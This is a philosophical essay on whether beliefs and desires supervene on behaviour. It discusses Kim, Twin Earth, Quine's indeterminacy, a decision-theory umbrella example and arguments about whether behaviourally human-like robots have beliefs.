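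In his paper, Kim accepts that replicas differ in many psychological states. He remembers being strafed by a jet fighter in a war, but his replica only seems to remember it. When Kim thinks of Vienna, he pictures an old church there. His replica has the same image but isn't thinking of Vienna, because it has never had any contact with the city. Kim therefore limits his claim to what he calls internal states. A state is internal if something could be in it without existing at any other time, and without anything existing besides itself and its parts. Remembering isn't internal, because it requires a past. A belief about Mount Everest isn't internal either, because it requires the mountain. The belief that ghosts are malevolent is internal, since someone could hold it even if no ghosts existed.

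Kim claims that internal psychological states supervene on the body's present internal physical state, and that they are the only psychological states needed to explain behaviour. He defends the second claim by looking for an internal core in each psychological state that is not internal, such as knowing or remembering. A man who knows that turning a knob will light the stove turns the knob, but he would also turn it if he merely believed this. Similarly, seeming to remember produces the same movements as remembering.

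The belief about lizards and water is a problem for Kim's definition. Perhaps nobody could have it in a world without water. Then it is not internal, and Kim's claims about internal states don't cover it or many other ordinary beliefs about substances and species. Or perhaps a lone chemist in a world without water could work out that H2O was possible and form beliefs about it. Then beliefs about water are internal by Kim's definition. But Oscar has them and his twin doesn't, which contradicts Kim's claim that internal states supervene on what is inside the body.

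Kim's positive argument for supervenience resembles the one he later gave in 2007. A person and a replica respond to the same stimuli with the same behaviour. We explain the person's responses by positing psychological states, so to be consistent we must posit the same states in the replica. Kim starts from a physical replica, but his reasoning uses only the fact that the two respond alike, so if it were sound, it would apply to any behavioural duplicate. But when the insides differ, the best explanation of the same responses may differ too, as it does for the umbrella devices with the switches and the dial. The argument is much safer for physical replicas, though even for them Kim left open the question of felt experience.

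### Narrow content

Many philosophers say that Oscar and his twin share narrow content, which depends only on what is inside a person, but differ in wide content, which also depends on the world. One way to explain narrow content is as a rule that assigns a wide content to each environment. The rule Oscar and his twin share assigns a content about H2O on Earth and one about XYZ on Twin Earth. The sentence "I am hungry" works similarly, since it has one meaning in English but is about whoever says it.

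Stich doubts that what replicas share is a kind of belief. He thinks a belief must represent something and be true or false, and what they share meets neither condition by itself if it is the same whether the liquid is H2O or XYZ. The comparison with "I am hungry" suggests an answer. The meaning all speakers share isn't true or false, but each speaker uses the sentence to say something that is. Likewise, Oscar and his twin each have a state that is true or false in his own surroundings, so each has a belief, and we can still classify the two beliefs together by what they have in common. Stich could rightly reply that this isn't the everyday classification, since we normally report beliefs by saying what they are about. But it would be enough to explain why both men lower their buckets.

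Twin Earth and the arthritis case refute the claim that behavioural duplicates share full content, unless duplicates must also share surroundings and history. Kim can hardly object, since he held in 2005 that thinking about things requires causal contact with them. The examples don't refute the claim that duplicates share narrow content, because the duplicates in them are all alike inside. For the same reason, the examples don't support that claim for duplicates that differ inside, and a look-up machine may have no narrow content to share.

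Kim's first premise in 2007 was only about "the capacity for intentional states", and this modest claim also survives, at least if having the capacity means being able to acquire beliefs. Davidson and Dretske would both say that Swampman has this capacity, because it can acquire the history it lacks. Millikan would disagree, since no amount of experience would give it ancestors. But her reasons for requiring ancestors are weaker than the reasons for thinking that Oscar and his twin have different beliefs about what is in their wells.

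## Whether the same behaviour can fit different beliefs and desires

A creature's behaviour may not show which beliefs and desires it has, even if it shows that the creature has some, because an interpreter can often attribute different beliefs and still explain the same behaviour by attributing different desires too.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine raised a problem of this kind about language in 1960. He imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". In later tests the speaker says yes to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and no when there isn't one. But as Anderson explains, this behaviour fits the translations "undetached rabbit part" and "manifestation of rabbithood" just as well as "rabbit". Pointing doesn't settle which is right, because anyone who points to a rabbit also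 points to part of one.

The linguist might point to the ears and then the tail, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Ears and tail are different parts of one rabbit, so a yes seems to favour translating "gavagai" as "rabbit". But the linguist first has to translate the words for "is the same as", and they might mean "belongs to the same animal as". In a similar example from the encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman*, a question translated as "Is this the same rabbit as that?" could also be translated as "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?", where a stage is a brief slice of a rabbit's life. The linguist can always make up for an odd translation of one word with an odd translation of another.

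Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate. There is "no fact of the matter" about which translation is correct, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* puts it. He also gave an example from a real language, the Japanese for "five oxen", which contains a numeral, a word for oxen and a short word used in counting animals. One can treat the counting word as part of the numeral, or read the phrase like "five head of cattle", with the word for oxen meaning cattle in general. According to a passage quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine thought neither account was right or wrong.

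This is a minor problem for belief. A rabbit is present exactly when undetached rabbit parts are, so the speaker's belief is true in the same circumstances on either translation. If the content of a belief is just the set of circumstances in which it would be true, the speaker has the same belief either way. The problem is more serious if behaviour also leaves open how likely someone thinks rain is, or how much she minds getting wet.

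### Two reasons to take an umbrella

Suppose A and B are each deciding whether to take an umbrella. The table shows how likely each thinks rain is, and how much each wants the possible outcomes, in units of utility.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Utility of having an umbrella in the rain | 6 | 12 |
| Utility of having none in the rain | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of having an umbrella in dry weather | 3 | 2 |
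| Utility of having none in dry weather | 6 | 4 |

To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add the results:

- A, with umbrella: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5
- A, without: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3
- B, with umbrella: 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.5
- B, without: 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 4 = 3

A and B both take an umbrella. A takes hers because she thinks rain is as likely as not. B thinks it will probably stay dry, but he cares more than A does about how things go if it rains.

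The match isn't a coincidence. B's utilities come from A's by a rule, which Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, states in general form. For any outcome x in any state of the world s,

u_B(x, s) = [p_A(s) / p_B(s)] × u_A(x, s).

B's probability for rain is half of A's, so the rule doubles A's utilities for rain. His probability for dry weather is one and a half times hers, so the rule multiplies her utilities for dry weather by two-thirds. B's probabilities then cancel in the calculation of his expected utilities, leaving A's expected utilities. A and B therefore agree about every option with an outcome in rain and an outcome in dry weather, not just about umbrellas. The rule works for any number of states and any probabilities B might have, provided that neither he nor A gives any state a probability of zero.

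Offering A and B bets may not tell them apart. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that the bets people would accept reveal how probable they think things are. Suppose A and B are each offered a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry. A has no preference because she thinks the two are equally likely. B has no preference because he thinks rain is a third as likely as dry weather but values £10 three times as much on a wet day. Judging by their bets, both give rain a probability of 0.5.

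### What Savage assumes

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that seems to rule out B's description. He showed that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they fit exactly one set of probabilities, together with utilities that are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. This is true only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. On that assumption £10 is worth as much on a wet day as on a dry one, which fits A's description but not B's. (A does value having an umbrella differently in rain and in sunshine, but Savage can count staying dry in a storm and carrying a useless umbrella as different outcomes.)

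The assumption isn't a fact about anyone's choices. A and B have the same preferences, so if A's satisfy Savage's axioms, B's do too. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the economist Edi Karni calls the assumption "devoid of behavioral content". He adds that we can't use someone's choices to test whether the probabilities Savage assigns to her are the ones she really believes.

An example that Baccelli takes from earlier work shows that the beliefs we infer from someone's preferences depend on what we assume has a constant value for her. Suppose Maria is indifferent between ten crowns if the left wins an election and ten crowns if the right wins. A crown will buy one ducat if the left wins and half a ducat if the right wins. If a crown is worth the same to her either way, she must think the two results equally likely. But if a ducat is worth the same to her either way, we should count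 her winnings in ducats, and she is indifferent between ten if the left wins and five if the right wins. Assuming that she values money in proportion to its amount, she must then give the left a probability of one third.

Savage's theorem also requires people to have preferences about some very strange options. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that these include acts with the same outcome in every state. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she must have preferences about an act whose outcome is the same whether the meteorite strikes or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. Few people can have considered such an act, and it is hard to see how anyone could offer it to them.

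The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory makes weaker assumptions about people, but we also learn less from it. Suppose Karla would like to have a successful career. One proposition is that she will have one and it will snow in London this December. Another is that she will have one and it will snow in Copenhagen this December. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, her preferences normally fix only the product of each proposition's probability and utility, so they can leave open which proposition she thinks is more likely. (They mention an exception for people who can always imagine something better, without limit.) James Joyce solves the problem by adding a separate ranking of propositions by how likely the person thinks they are. But that ranking is a fact about what the person believes, and preferences don't determine it.

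### Trying to tell A and B apart

Choosing between options is only part of behaviour. Behavioural duplicates must also match in what they would do if they could control the weather, how they would learn, and what they would say.

Suppose A and B each have a button that controls whether it rains. A is indifferent between certain rain with an umbrella and certain dry weather without one, since each has a utility of 6. B prefers the rain with an umbrella, which has a utility of 12 for him, while the dry weather without one has a utility of 4. Many decision theorists think that only choices like these, where people can influence which state comes about, could reveal what they believe. Baccelli argues that other choices sometimes can, though not if people simply maximise expected utility. He also points out that even the button helps only if we assume that utilities don't depend on the act. If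 B cares less about a wet day when he has caused the rain, he can match A again. This would be an odd desire, but his behaviour doesn't rule it out.

Forecasts also seem to distinguish A from B. Suppose a forecaster tells both of them that the chance of rain is 25 per cent. A trusts the forecast, lowers her probability to 0.25 and leaves her umbrella at home, since her expected utility is now 4.5 without it and 3.75 with it. B already thought the chance was 25 per cent, so if he also trusts the forecast he will still take his umbrella. To leave it at home as A does, he must lower his probability to 0.1, which gives him an expected utility of 3.6 without the umbrella and 3 with it. He must therefore think forecasters exaggerate the odds of rain threefold.

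B must also say what A says, so if A answers "fifty-fifty" when asked how likely rain is, B does too. Perhaps B wants to give an accurate figure but cares three times as much about accuracy when it rains. If he judges accuracy by the square of the error, as people often do in scoring forecasts, the best figure to announce is exactly 0.5. Or perhaps he hides his opinion as completely as the X-worlder hides his pain.

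So B can match A in all these ways, but only if we keep adding odd beliefs and desires to his description. If he trusted the forecaster or said what he thought, he would behave differently from A. The need for these additions is a good reason to interpret almost anyone who behaves this way as being like A, but it doesn't show that B is impossible.

### Charity, simplicity and Lewis's other constraints

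Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, a paper with the same title as Davidson's of the year before, asks how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what he believes, wants and means. He proposes six principles that a correct interpretation should satisfy, at least approximately:

- Charity: Karl believes and wants what he should, given his life so far. More exactly, there is a way of learning from evidence that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's to roughly his, and a set of basic values that would similarly yield both our desires and his.
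- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons to move as he does. Ideally, each movement has the highest expected utility of those open to him.
- Truthfulness: he and the people he talks to try to speak the truth in their language, and expect this of one another.
- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the conditions under which each of his sentences is true.
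- Manifestation: the sentences he is disposed to utter normally express what he believes, unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy.
- Triangle: he has the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours.

A's description and B's satisfy Rationalization equally well, because both give the same expected utilities. Charity favours A's, since most of us don't think that everything matters three times as much on wet days, or distrust forecasters for no reason. Manifestation favours it too, because B says "fifty-fifty" without believing it. This mismatch would disappear if "fifty-fifty" meant one chance in four when B talks about rain, but he also says it about tossing a coin, and Generativity counts against giving the phrase a special meaning for rain.

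Simplicity also favours A's description, because it needs only one value for £10. Bennett uses a similar idea to interpret animals. A monkey that gives its leopard cry may want its companions to believe that a leopard is near, or may only want them to climb trees. Bennett prefers the less sophisticated desire unless the cries occur in a range of situations that only the more sophisticated desire would unify. Further observation of the monkey could settle which desire it has, for instance by showing whether it also calls when its companions would use the warning in some other way, but no further observation of behaviour would distinguish A from B.

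We use these principles to get from other facts to an interpretation, and none of them is itself a fact about behaviour. This doesn't yet refute the claim that belief supervenes on behaviour. Suppose that to have a belief is just to be a creature whose best interpretation includes it, and that the best interpretation depends only on behaviour. Then behavioural duplicates have the same best interpretation, and so the same beliefs. If A's description is the best one, B's is a bad description of A.

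But under Lewis's principle of charity, the beliefs we should attribute to Karl depend on the evidence he has had as well as his behaviour. Suppose Karl grew up in a place where the official forecasts exaggerated the odds of rain threefold and everyone knew it. His neighbours use the same inflated figures when they talk about the weather, and whether his family could eat that week depended on whether it rained. B's description makes good sense of him, and in his community "fifty-fifty", said about rain, may well mean one chance in four. Someone with a more ordinary past could have exactly the same dispositions today, and A's description would be better for her. We would then have to attribute different beliefs to behavioural duplicates.

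Lewis could accept this, because his evidence includes everything physical about Karl, from his physical history to the smallest parts of his body, and not just his behaviour. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis adds that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic" way, and that we also need to consider others of Karl's kind. His constraints may make belief determinate, but they do so using facts that two behavioural duplicates need not share.

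A defender of Kim could insist on a version of charity that ignores Karl's past, and both people would then count as A. But we would have to say that Karl trusts forecasts he has every reason to distrust, even though everything he does makes equally good sense if he distrusts them.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that charity can't help until we know something about a person's mind. To work out what Karla should conclude from a dark sky, we need to know what she thought she saw and how likely she thought rain was, given a sky like that. This is a bigger problem for an interpreter who wants to start with charity than for Lewis's suggestion that we compare complete interpretations and ask which best satisfies all the principles.

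### A real difference or no fact

Suppose that the behavioural facts, together with any principles that use only those facts, rule out neither description. Perhaps one person really has A's beliefs and desires while another, who would do exactly the same things, really has B's. Supervenience on behaviour then fails. Or perhaps there is no fact about which description is right for either person. Then the two people don't differ, because both descriptions are equally available for both, a point Lewis makes about two physically identical Karls. Supervenience can still hold in this case, but neither person has a definite opinion about how likely rain is.

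Suppose Frank saves very little for his eighties. He may think he will probably die before then, or he may expect to live that long but care less about what happens to him at that age. It is natural to think that these explanations really differ. If the first is right and Frank is in excellent health, he has misjudged his chances of living that long. If the second is right, he may have judged them correctly. Someone who says there is no fact about which explanation is correct has to accept that there may be no fact about whether Frank has made this mistake.

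Behaviour alone doesn't settle what a person believes, but a functionalist can look inside the head for the difference between two people who behave alike. Suppose scientists found one mechanism in the brain that responded to clouds and barometers, another that responded to how much was at stake in each kind of weather, and a third that multiplied their outputs. If the first mechanism's output was one half in one person and one quarter in another, we would have good reason to say that they disagreed about the chance of rain. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson don't find it even remotely plausible that anyone could read beliefs and desires directly from the physical facts without going through preferences. They are right that nobody has shown how to do this in general, but a discovery of this kind would be a start. Others would look for the difference in conscious experience.

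Lewis also resists widespread indeterminacy. He accepts that there may be no perfect interpretation of someone, such as a compulsive thief with confused desires, and that several compromises may then be equally good. But he doesn't believe that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still differ about what someone believes or wants. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude that there were more constraints to find. He calls this his credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it would be foolhardy to expect decision theory to supply the missing constraint.

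Quine wrote that if people's speech dispositions don't settle whether two expressions mean the same, "so much the worse for the terminology of meaning".

Dennett accepts that the same behaviour can fit different beliefs. In "Real Patterns", he imagines two people, Brown and Jones, whose interpretations of a woman called Ella mostly agree but sometimes lead to different predictions. Brown might predict that she will kill herself, while Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his mistake as one of the errors that any manageable interpretation will make, just as Brown does when he is wrong about whether she will order steak or lobster. If the two interpretations do equally well in the long run, Dennett thinks no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella believes.

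A's description and B's never lead to different predictions, so Dennett has even less reason to look for a hidden fact that makes one of them right. He allows that an interpretation is wrong if its defenders have to keep inventing far-fetched explanations to save it. That might be enough to reject B's description of someone with an ordinary past, but it wouldn't be enough in Karl's case.

Dennett rejects Davidson's view that indeterminacy is as harmless as the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, and the umbrella example suggests he is right. Switching temperature scales never changes which of two days was warmer, or whether they were equally warm. But A's and B's descriptions differ on whether the person thinks rain is as likely as dry weather, which is something ordinary speakers care about.

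In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Bennett agrees with Dennett that if no evidence settles whether an animal believes one thing or another, we shouldn't say that one of them is secretly true. But he doesn't claim to know how much indeterminacy there is. He also thinks thoughts could be indeterminate even if Quine is wrong that linguistic meaning is, because sentences have separately meaningful parts and thoughts don't.

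Neither answer suits Kim very well. If A and B really differ, he must give up the claim that behaviour fixes belief, though he can still say that inner causes fix it, as his 2005 premise allows. If there is no fact about which description is right, he can keep supervenience, but then "she took the umbrella because she thought rain was as likely as not" is no more correct than "she took it because she thought rain unlikely but cared more about what happens on wet days". Kim wanted beliefs to be inner states that explain what people do, but on this second answer only the combination of belief and desire explains it.

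This is easier to accept for some creatures than for others. A squirrel that buries nuts may expect a hard winter, or it may think one unlikely but have more at stake if it comes. It can't tell us which, or respond to a forecast, and we lose little by saying there is no answer. Frank can discuss his health, read mortality tables and explain why he isn't saving. It is much harder to believe that there could still be no fact about whether he expects to reach eighty.

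## Robots that behave exactly as people do

Suppose engineers built a robot that does everything Frank does, including reading mortality tables and putting off opening a savings account, and that would do whatever he would do in any other situation. According to Kim's 2007 argument, we can't deny that the robot has beliefs and desires, and it has the same ones as Frank because beliefs and desires supervene on behaviour. If there is no fact about whether Frank expects to reach eighty, there is no fact about whether the robot does either. Kim's 2005 premise gives the same result only if the robot's inner states also have the same causes and effects as Frank's.

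Kim leaves open whether the robot feels anything when it thinks about old age. In a note to *Consciousness and the Mind-Body Problem*, he says that one can consistently hold both that qualia arise from biological processes and that an electromechanical robot could be functionally indistinguishable from us without having them. In another note, he suggests that intentional states might be functional states while qualia are identical with particular states of the brain. If so, a silicon robot could believe everything Frank believes but could never have his pains. Kim calls this an intriguing possibility but does not pursue it.

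Someone who says that the robot would "only be imitating" Frank could mean that behaving exactly like Frank isn't enough to give the robot his beliefs. Or they could mean that the behaviour of a machine like this is poor evidence that it has beliefs, even if it does have them. Kim's claim that belief supervenes on behaviour conflicts only with the first of these views.

### Robby and Sally

Anderson quotes Kim's argument to attack it, and his attack is of the first kind. In his story, set in 2050, John has spent his fortune on a robot, Robby. Anderson stipulates that Robby meets whatever functional conditions belief requires but has no conscious experience. John sends Robby to a distant planet, Px, to find C1, a rare compound used to make a valuable medicine. Ordinary sensors don't work in the planet's storms and dense gases, so Robby has special ones. Robby correctly reports that there are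 about 4 kilograms of C1 between 0.5 and 0.75 metres down, and asks whether to extract it.

After a few years nobody wants to buy C1, so John moves Robby to another planet, Py, which is rich in an industrial solvent, C2. By chance, Robby's C1 detector responds to C2 there, so he makes the same announcement as before, but now only when there are 40 pounds of C2 between 50 and 75 feet down. To make Robby's speech fit the facts, John installs a three-dollar translation module between his language centre and his voice box. It changes "C1" to "C2" and converts the numbers. A second module, behind the microphones, reverses these changes in what Robby hears. Robby's central system still produces the sentence that he wants to extract C1 to provide the world with a medicine. Everyone else hears him say that he wants to extract C2 to provide it with a solvent, but his central system receives the original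 sentence about C1.

Anderson says that Kim would have to agree that Robby now has intentions about C2, since intentional states supervene on behaviour and all Robby's behaviour fits C2. This doesn't follow from supervenience alone. Robby's desires don't have to change when his behaviour does, and we can't infer from supervenience which desires go with which behaviour.

A second robot would improve the argument. Suppose a company builds a robot, Petra, to mine C2 on Py. She has no modules, and her central system produces sentences about C2 and solvents. If Petra wants C2, and Robby would move and speak exactly as she would in every situation, then by supervenience Robby wants C2 too. It would follow that John changed what Robby wants, at a cost of about six dollars, without altering the part of Robby that makes plans.

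But Robby and Petra are probably not behavioural duplicates. Suppose each of them watches a silent film of their cargo arriving at a paint factory. The modules change only words, so Robby's central system learns that his cargo isn't going to a hospital, and he may stop digging while Petra carries on. Kim could then say that Robby still wants to supply medicine. To remove the difference, John would have to translate everything Robby sees as well as what he hears. The modules would then be doing much of Robby's perceiving for him, and it would be less obvious that he still wanted C1.

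In Anderson's other case, he imagines kidnapping his neighbour Sally and taking her to an alien planet. Her senses malfunction there in such a regular way that she thinks she is at home growing flowers, her favourite activity, when she is actually mining C2 and making him rich. He secretly puts two translation devices in her brain to make her speech fit the mining. It would be outrageous for him to claim that Sally now wants to mine C2, and that he has merely repaired a fault in the connection between her words and the world. But John describes what he did to Robby the same way, and the two cases have the same functional structure. Anderson concludes that any theory that accepts John's description must also accept the kidnapper's.

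Anderson is surely right about what Sally wants. But he also says that if she discovered the truth after fifty years, she would scream that she had thought she was raising plants. Someone who wanted to mine C2 wouldn't be shocked to find that she was in a mine. So Sally isn't a behavioural duplicate of such a person, and Kim can agree with Anderson about her.

### Where Robby ends

What Robby wants also depends on whether the modules are part of him. If they are, Robby is a machine that talks about C2 and digs it up. If they are devices that John has attached to him, Robby talks about C1 and the devices misreport what he says. Anderson calls the problem of deciding between these the composition problem. He thinks a functional theory can't solve it without being arbitrary, because the modules have the same causes and effects wherever we draw the line around Robby.

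The same question came up about Peacocke's Martian marionette, when Kim's defenders wanted to count the distant computer as part of the creature. Pelczar makes the question more precise with the term "operational surface", which means the parts of a brain that directly receive signals from the body or send signals to it. But we can find the operational surface only if we already know what belongs to the brain. The modules are on the surface of Robby's brain if they belong to it, and otherwise the surface is just behind them.

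A functionalist could answer Anderson by looking at how widely each part is connected with the rest. Robby's central system links C1 with medicine, patients and his plans for tomorrow, whereas a module only swaps one word for another. Similarly, if an interpreter at a summit turns a president's remark about wheat into one about steel, the president doesn't start thinking about steel. The same reasoning applies to Sally, because the devices in her brain are no better connected than Robby's modules. This test won't give a clear answer about every possible device, but people also disagree about whether a pacemaker is part of the person who has one, and that disagreement seldom matters.

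Kim can use this answer only if he relies on his 2005 premise. We have to look inside the robot to say how widely a part is connected, and a claim about behaviour alone doesn't allow that.

Functionalists could also answer by appealing to externalism. If Oscar moved to Twin Earth without knowing it, his word "water" would at first still refer to H2O, but on the standard view it would refer to XYZ after he had lived there long enough. Robby's inner term "C1" might likewise come to mean C2 once he had worked on Py long enough, with or without modules. Anderson objects that nothing determines how long is long enough, whether a week or six months. He adds that the kidnapper could stop deceiving Sally just by waiting until her thoughts about plants became thoughts about C2, because she would then be getting what she wanted.

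The objection about timing isn't very damaging. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and now names an island, and nobody can say on which day it changed. Sally's case is a stronger objection, but a functionalist could reply that most of her thoughts wouldn't change, because she still remembers her garden and still expects plants to grow from seeds. Anderson allows in a footnote that some of her uses of "plant" might come to refer to C2 while others didn't.

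### Whether moral status comes first

Anderson thinks that Sally's thoughts have definite content because it matters to her how we interpret them, and because she matters to us. He concludes that only a moral patient (something that deserves moral concern) can have beliefs. A dog walking to its bowl may believe that there is food in it, but a thermostat has no beliefs about the temperature. Anderson would therefore ask what we owe a machine before asking whether it has beliefs, which reverses the order people usually assume. Until someone shows that Robby is a moral patient, his words mean only what John finds it useful to take them to mean.

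It is hard to see how moral status could determine what anyone believes. Two dinner guests with the same moral status can disagree about who wrote a play. Anderson answers that the conscious states that give Sally her moral status also fix the content of her thoughts. But then experience, rather than moral status, fixes the content, and he has to explain how, just as other defenders of phenomenal intentionality do. He accepts that his theory and theirs may apply to exactly the same creatures in the actual world. The theories could apply to different creatures if something other than consciousness were valuable in itself, or if a conscious creature had only experiences that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

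Sally's case even suggests the opposite order in one respect, because we know that the kidnapper wronged her by deceiving her about the flowers because we already know that she wanted to grow them. Anderson can reply that her wants would carry no moral weight if she weren't a moral patient. That may be true, but it concerns what we owe her, and she could have those wants whether or not she is a moral patient.

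Anderson also argues that moral status would be decisive even if functionalism were true. Suppose Robby really wants C1 but feels nothing. John has to choose between leaving 25 people homeless and frustrating Robby's desire, which would cause no suffering. Anderson expects that we would treat Robby, for moral purposes, more like a thermostat than a person, so his being a believer would be "a hollow victory". This seems morally reasonable if Robby can't feel anything. But anyone working in the same mine would still want to know what Robby was looking for and whether he thought the roof of the next tunnel was safe.

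### Only living things

In *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, Douglas Long (2010) reports the philosopher Jay Rosenberg's argument that persons have special moral standing because of what they can do, such as speak, reason and act on purpose. On this view, a machine that could do these things would have the same standing. Rosenberg called it "protoplasmic chauvinism" to exclude such a machine because of what it was made of.

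Paul Ziff took the opposite view in "The Feelings of Robots" (1959). He argued that a robot can't be tired, because it is a mechanism and only living creatures can literally have feelings. He said similar things about reasoning and intentions, arguing that a robot might take your umbrella but couldn't borrow it, and might voice an apology without making one. He thought that calling a robot tired broke a rule of language, much as calling the number 17 tired would, so he wasn't predicting that engineers would fail.

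A rule of language can't settle much about whether robots that behave as people do have beliefs and desires. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) imagines robots who regard themselves as persons and eventually build machines of their own, which he calls ROBOTS. A robot philosopher argues that a ROBOT that "thinks that something is red" is merely in a certain physical state, whereas persons like itself really think. Even if the robots had a rule that reserved "thinks" for robots, they would learn nothing from it about what went on in ROBOTS. Ziff's rule about living things seems equally uninformative about what goes on in robots.

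Long suggests that we could speak of robots' thoughts and wants in a secondary sense, as children say a doll is in pain. But a doll's pain doesn't help anyone predict what the doll will do. If we say a robot wants to sell its house before the roof gets any worse, we can predict that it will ring an estate agent. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) makes a similar point about C3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*. We may decide to use "means what it says" only for things with feelings, but words get their meanings from their place in a complex network of relations, and that isn't up to us.

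Ziff also argued that a robot does whatever its maker decides. An engineer could make it act exhausted after lifting a feather. He inferred that there are no psychological truths about robots, only about the people who make them. But such a robot wouldn't behave exactly as a normal person does. Putnam answered some closely related arguments much as Block later did. He said that a robot with only stored routines would have no wit of its own, but one that grew up among people and learned from them could make jokes that its programmer didn't invent.

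Putnam adds that we too might have turned out to be artefacts, with superintelligent creators who had anticipated our every word. If the arguments about robots were sound, this discovery would show that we had never been conscious. His reply concerns consciousness, but it works at least as well for belief. Someone who learned that she had a designer would have a new belief about her origins, and it would be absurd for her to conclude that she had never believed anything.

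Long's own defence of Ziff depends less on grammar. He starts from Wittgenstein's remark that the idea of pain gets a foothold when we look at a wriggling fly, but not when we look at a stone. He then imagines a toy beetle with a watch battery that crawls realistically. Once we know it's a toy, its movements give us no evidence of a mind. He thinks this is because a fly is trying to get free, and its trying comes from needs it has as a living thing. He calls the behaviour of living humans and animals "animate behaviour" and holds that only this kind of behaviour justifies talk of beliefs and desires. In his view, Frank's robot moves as Frank does without behaving as he does, and Kim is wrong to think that this is enough.

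Long draws some of his material from Rosenberg, who thought that ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, lacked intelligence because it didn't care about anything. Rosenberg was more impressed by chimpanzees who had learned to sign, because they signed about things that concerned them, such as tickling, car rides and bananas. He thought machines might one day have concerns too. Long doubts it. A Mars probe looks for whatever interests its makers. Engineers could build a robot that recharged itself and grew aggressive if anyone interfered, but Long says that keeping it running would still be their concern, not the robot's.

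William Lycan disagrees. In the National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009), he describes Harry, a lifelike android who behaves in every circumstance as a talented adult would. Lycan is mainly interested in whether Harry has feelings, and he is puzzled by philosophers who readily credit Harry with beliefs but not experiences. Long, who credits Harry with neither, reports several of Lycan's arguments. Lycan doesn't see why it should matter whether a creature's purposes come from evolution or from engineers. Harry's program also changes with experience, and he picks up quirks from chance defects, so less and less of what he does comes from his designers.

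Lycan's next example is Hubert, whom scientists assemble from synthetic human cells. Hubert had makers just as Harry did, but hardly anyone would deny that he has a mind. Long accepts this, because Hubert is alive and his motives develop as any human being's do. But on Long's own view, Hubert can want things for himself even if his makers had plans for him. So having a designer with purposes doesn't prevent something from having purposes of its own, and Long has to rest his case on Harry not being alive.

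It is hard to see why being alive should matter so much to belief. Long takes his account of life from biology textbooks, which mention features such as growth, excretion, reproduction and DNA. None of these has much to do with believing that the roof leaks. A more promising idea is that a living thing can flourish or die, which helps to explain why it wants food and fears dogs. But people also want their team to win and want to know whether a theorem is true. These desires don't serve any obvious biological need, so Harry might be curious even if he can't be hungry.

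Lycan's third character is Henrietta. A virus attacks her nervous system, and surgeons replace her neurons with microchips until none are left. She goes on talking, writing poetry and reporting her sensations as before. Long allows that she might keep her mind as long as the rest of her body was alive. But he thinks that if the surgeons replaced the rest of her body too, the result would be an android repeating outdated information about Henrietta's feelings, because it would no longer need food, water or air. In replies to critics published by the National Humanities Center (2009), Lycan agrees that the example doesn't settle anything.

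That may be the right thing to say about her sensations, but Long's verdict is less plausible for her beliefs. Suppose that before the last operation Henrietta believes that her sister lives in Leeds and wants to visit her. Afterwards she buys a ticket to Leeds. Why should no longer needing air mean that she no longer has any idea where her sister lives? Each chip does the same job as the neuron it replaced, so a functionalist has a straightforward explanation of why her beliefs survive. (For the same reason, the example does nothing to show that behaviour alone would be enough.)

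Finding out that something isn't alive could still be a reason to doubt that it has a mind. Oswald Hanfling imagines Edward, a respected colleague who reveals after many years that he is artificial. Hanfling thinks we wouldn't take back what we had said about Edward's feelings. Long replies that we wouldn't believe Edward at first, and that if he proved it by taking himself apart, we might well take some of it back. Like someone who cut open a Newcomer, we might reasonably become less confident that he has a mind. But this doubt concerns our evidence, and Edward could have had beliefs all along.

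### Built to give the right signs

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, give a better reason for treating robots with suspicion. They first argue that we should assume aliens with behaviour as sophisticated as ours are conscious, unless we have some special reason for doubt. They assume that such behaviour has arisen, or will arise, independently at least a thousand times in the observable universe, so we would be strangely lucky if only we and a few others were conscious. We should therefore give Byrne's Newcomers the benefit of the doubt. But a friendly greeting from a robot built to copy human behaviour doesn't support the same conclusion, even if the robot behaves just as impressively.

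Their explanation comes from mimicry in nature. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and birds have learned to avoid anything with monarch markings. Viceroy butterflies have similar markings because birds that see the resemblance avoid them too. In general, mimicry involves a model, a mimic and a receiver. The model has an observable feature, S1, which normally indicates some further feature, F. The mimic has a similar feature, S2, because of how a receiver who treats S1 as a sign of F will respond to the similarity. A toy that says "hello" fits this pattern. Its sound resembles a human greeting because children enjoy the resemblance, not because the toy intends to greet anyone.

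The mimicry argument then runs as follows:

1. When something is a mimic, its having S2 is not normally enough reason to infer that it has F.
2. Many AI systems are mimics of the outward signs of consciousness.
3. So we can't infer that these systems are conscious from signs that would normally indicate consciousness in a human being.

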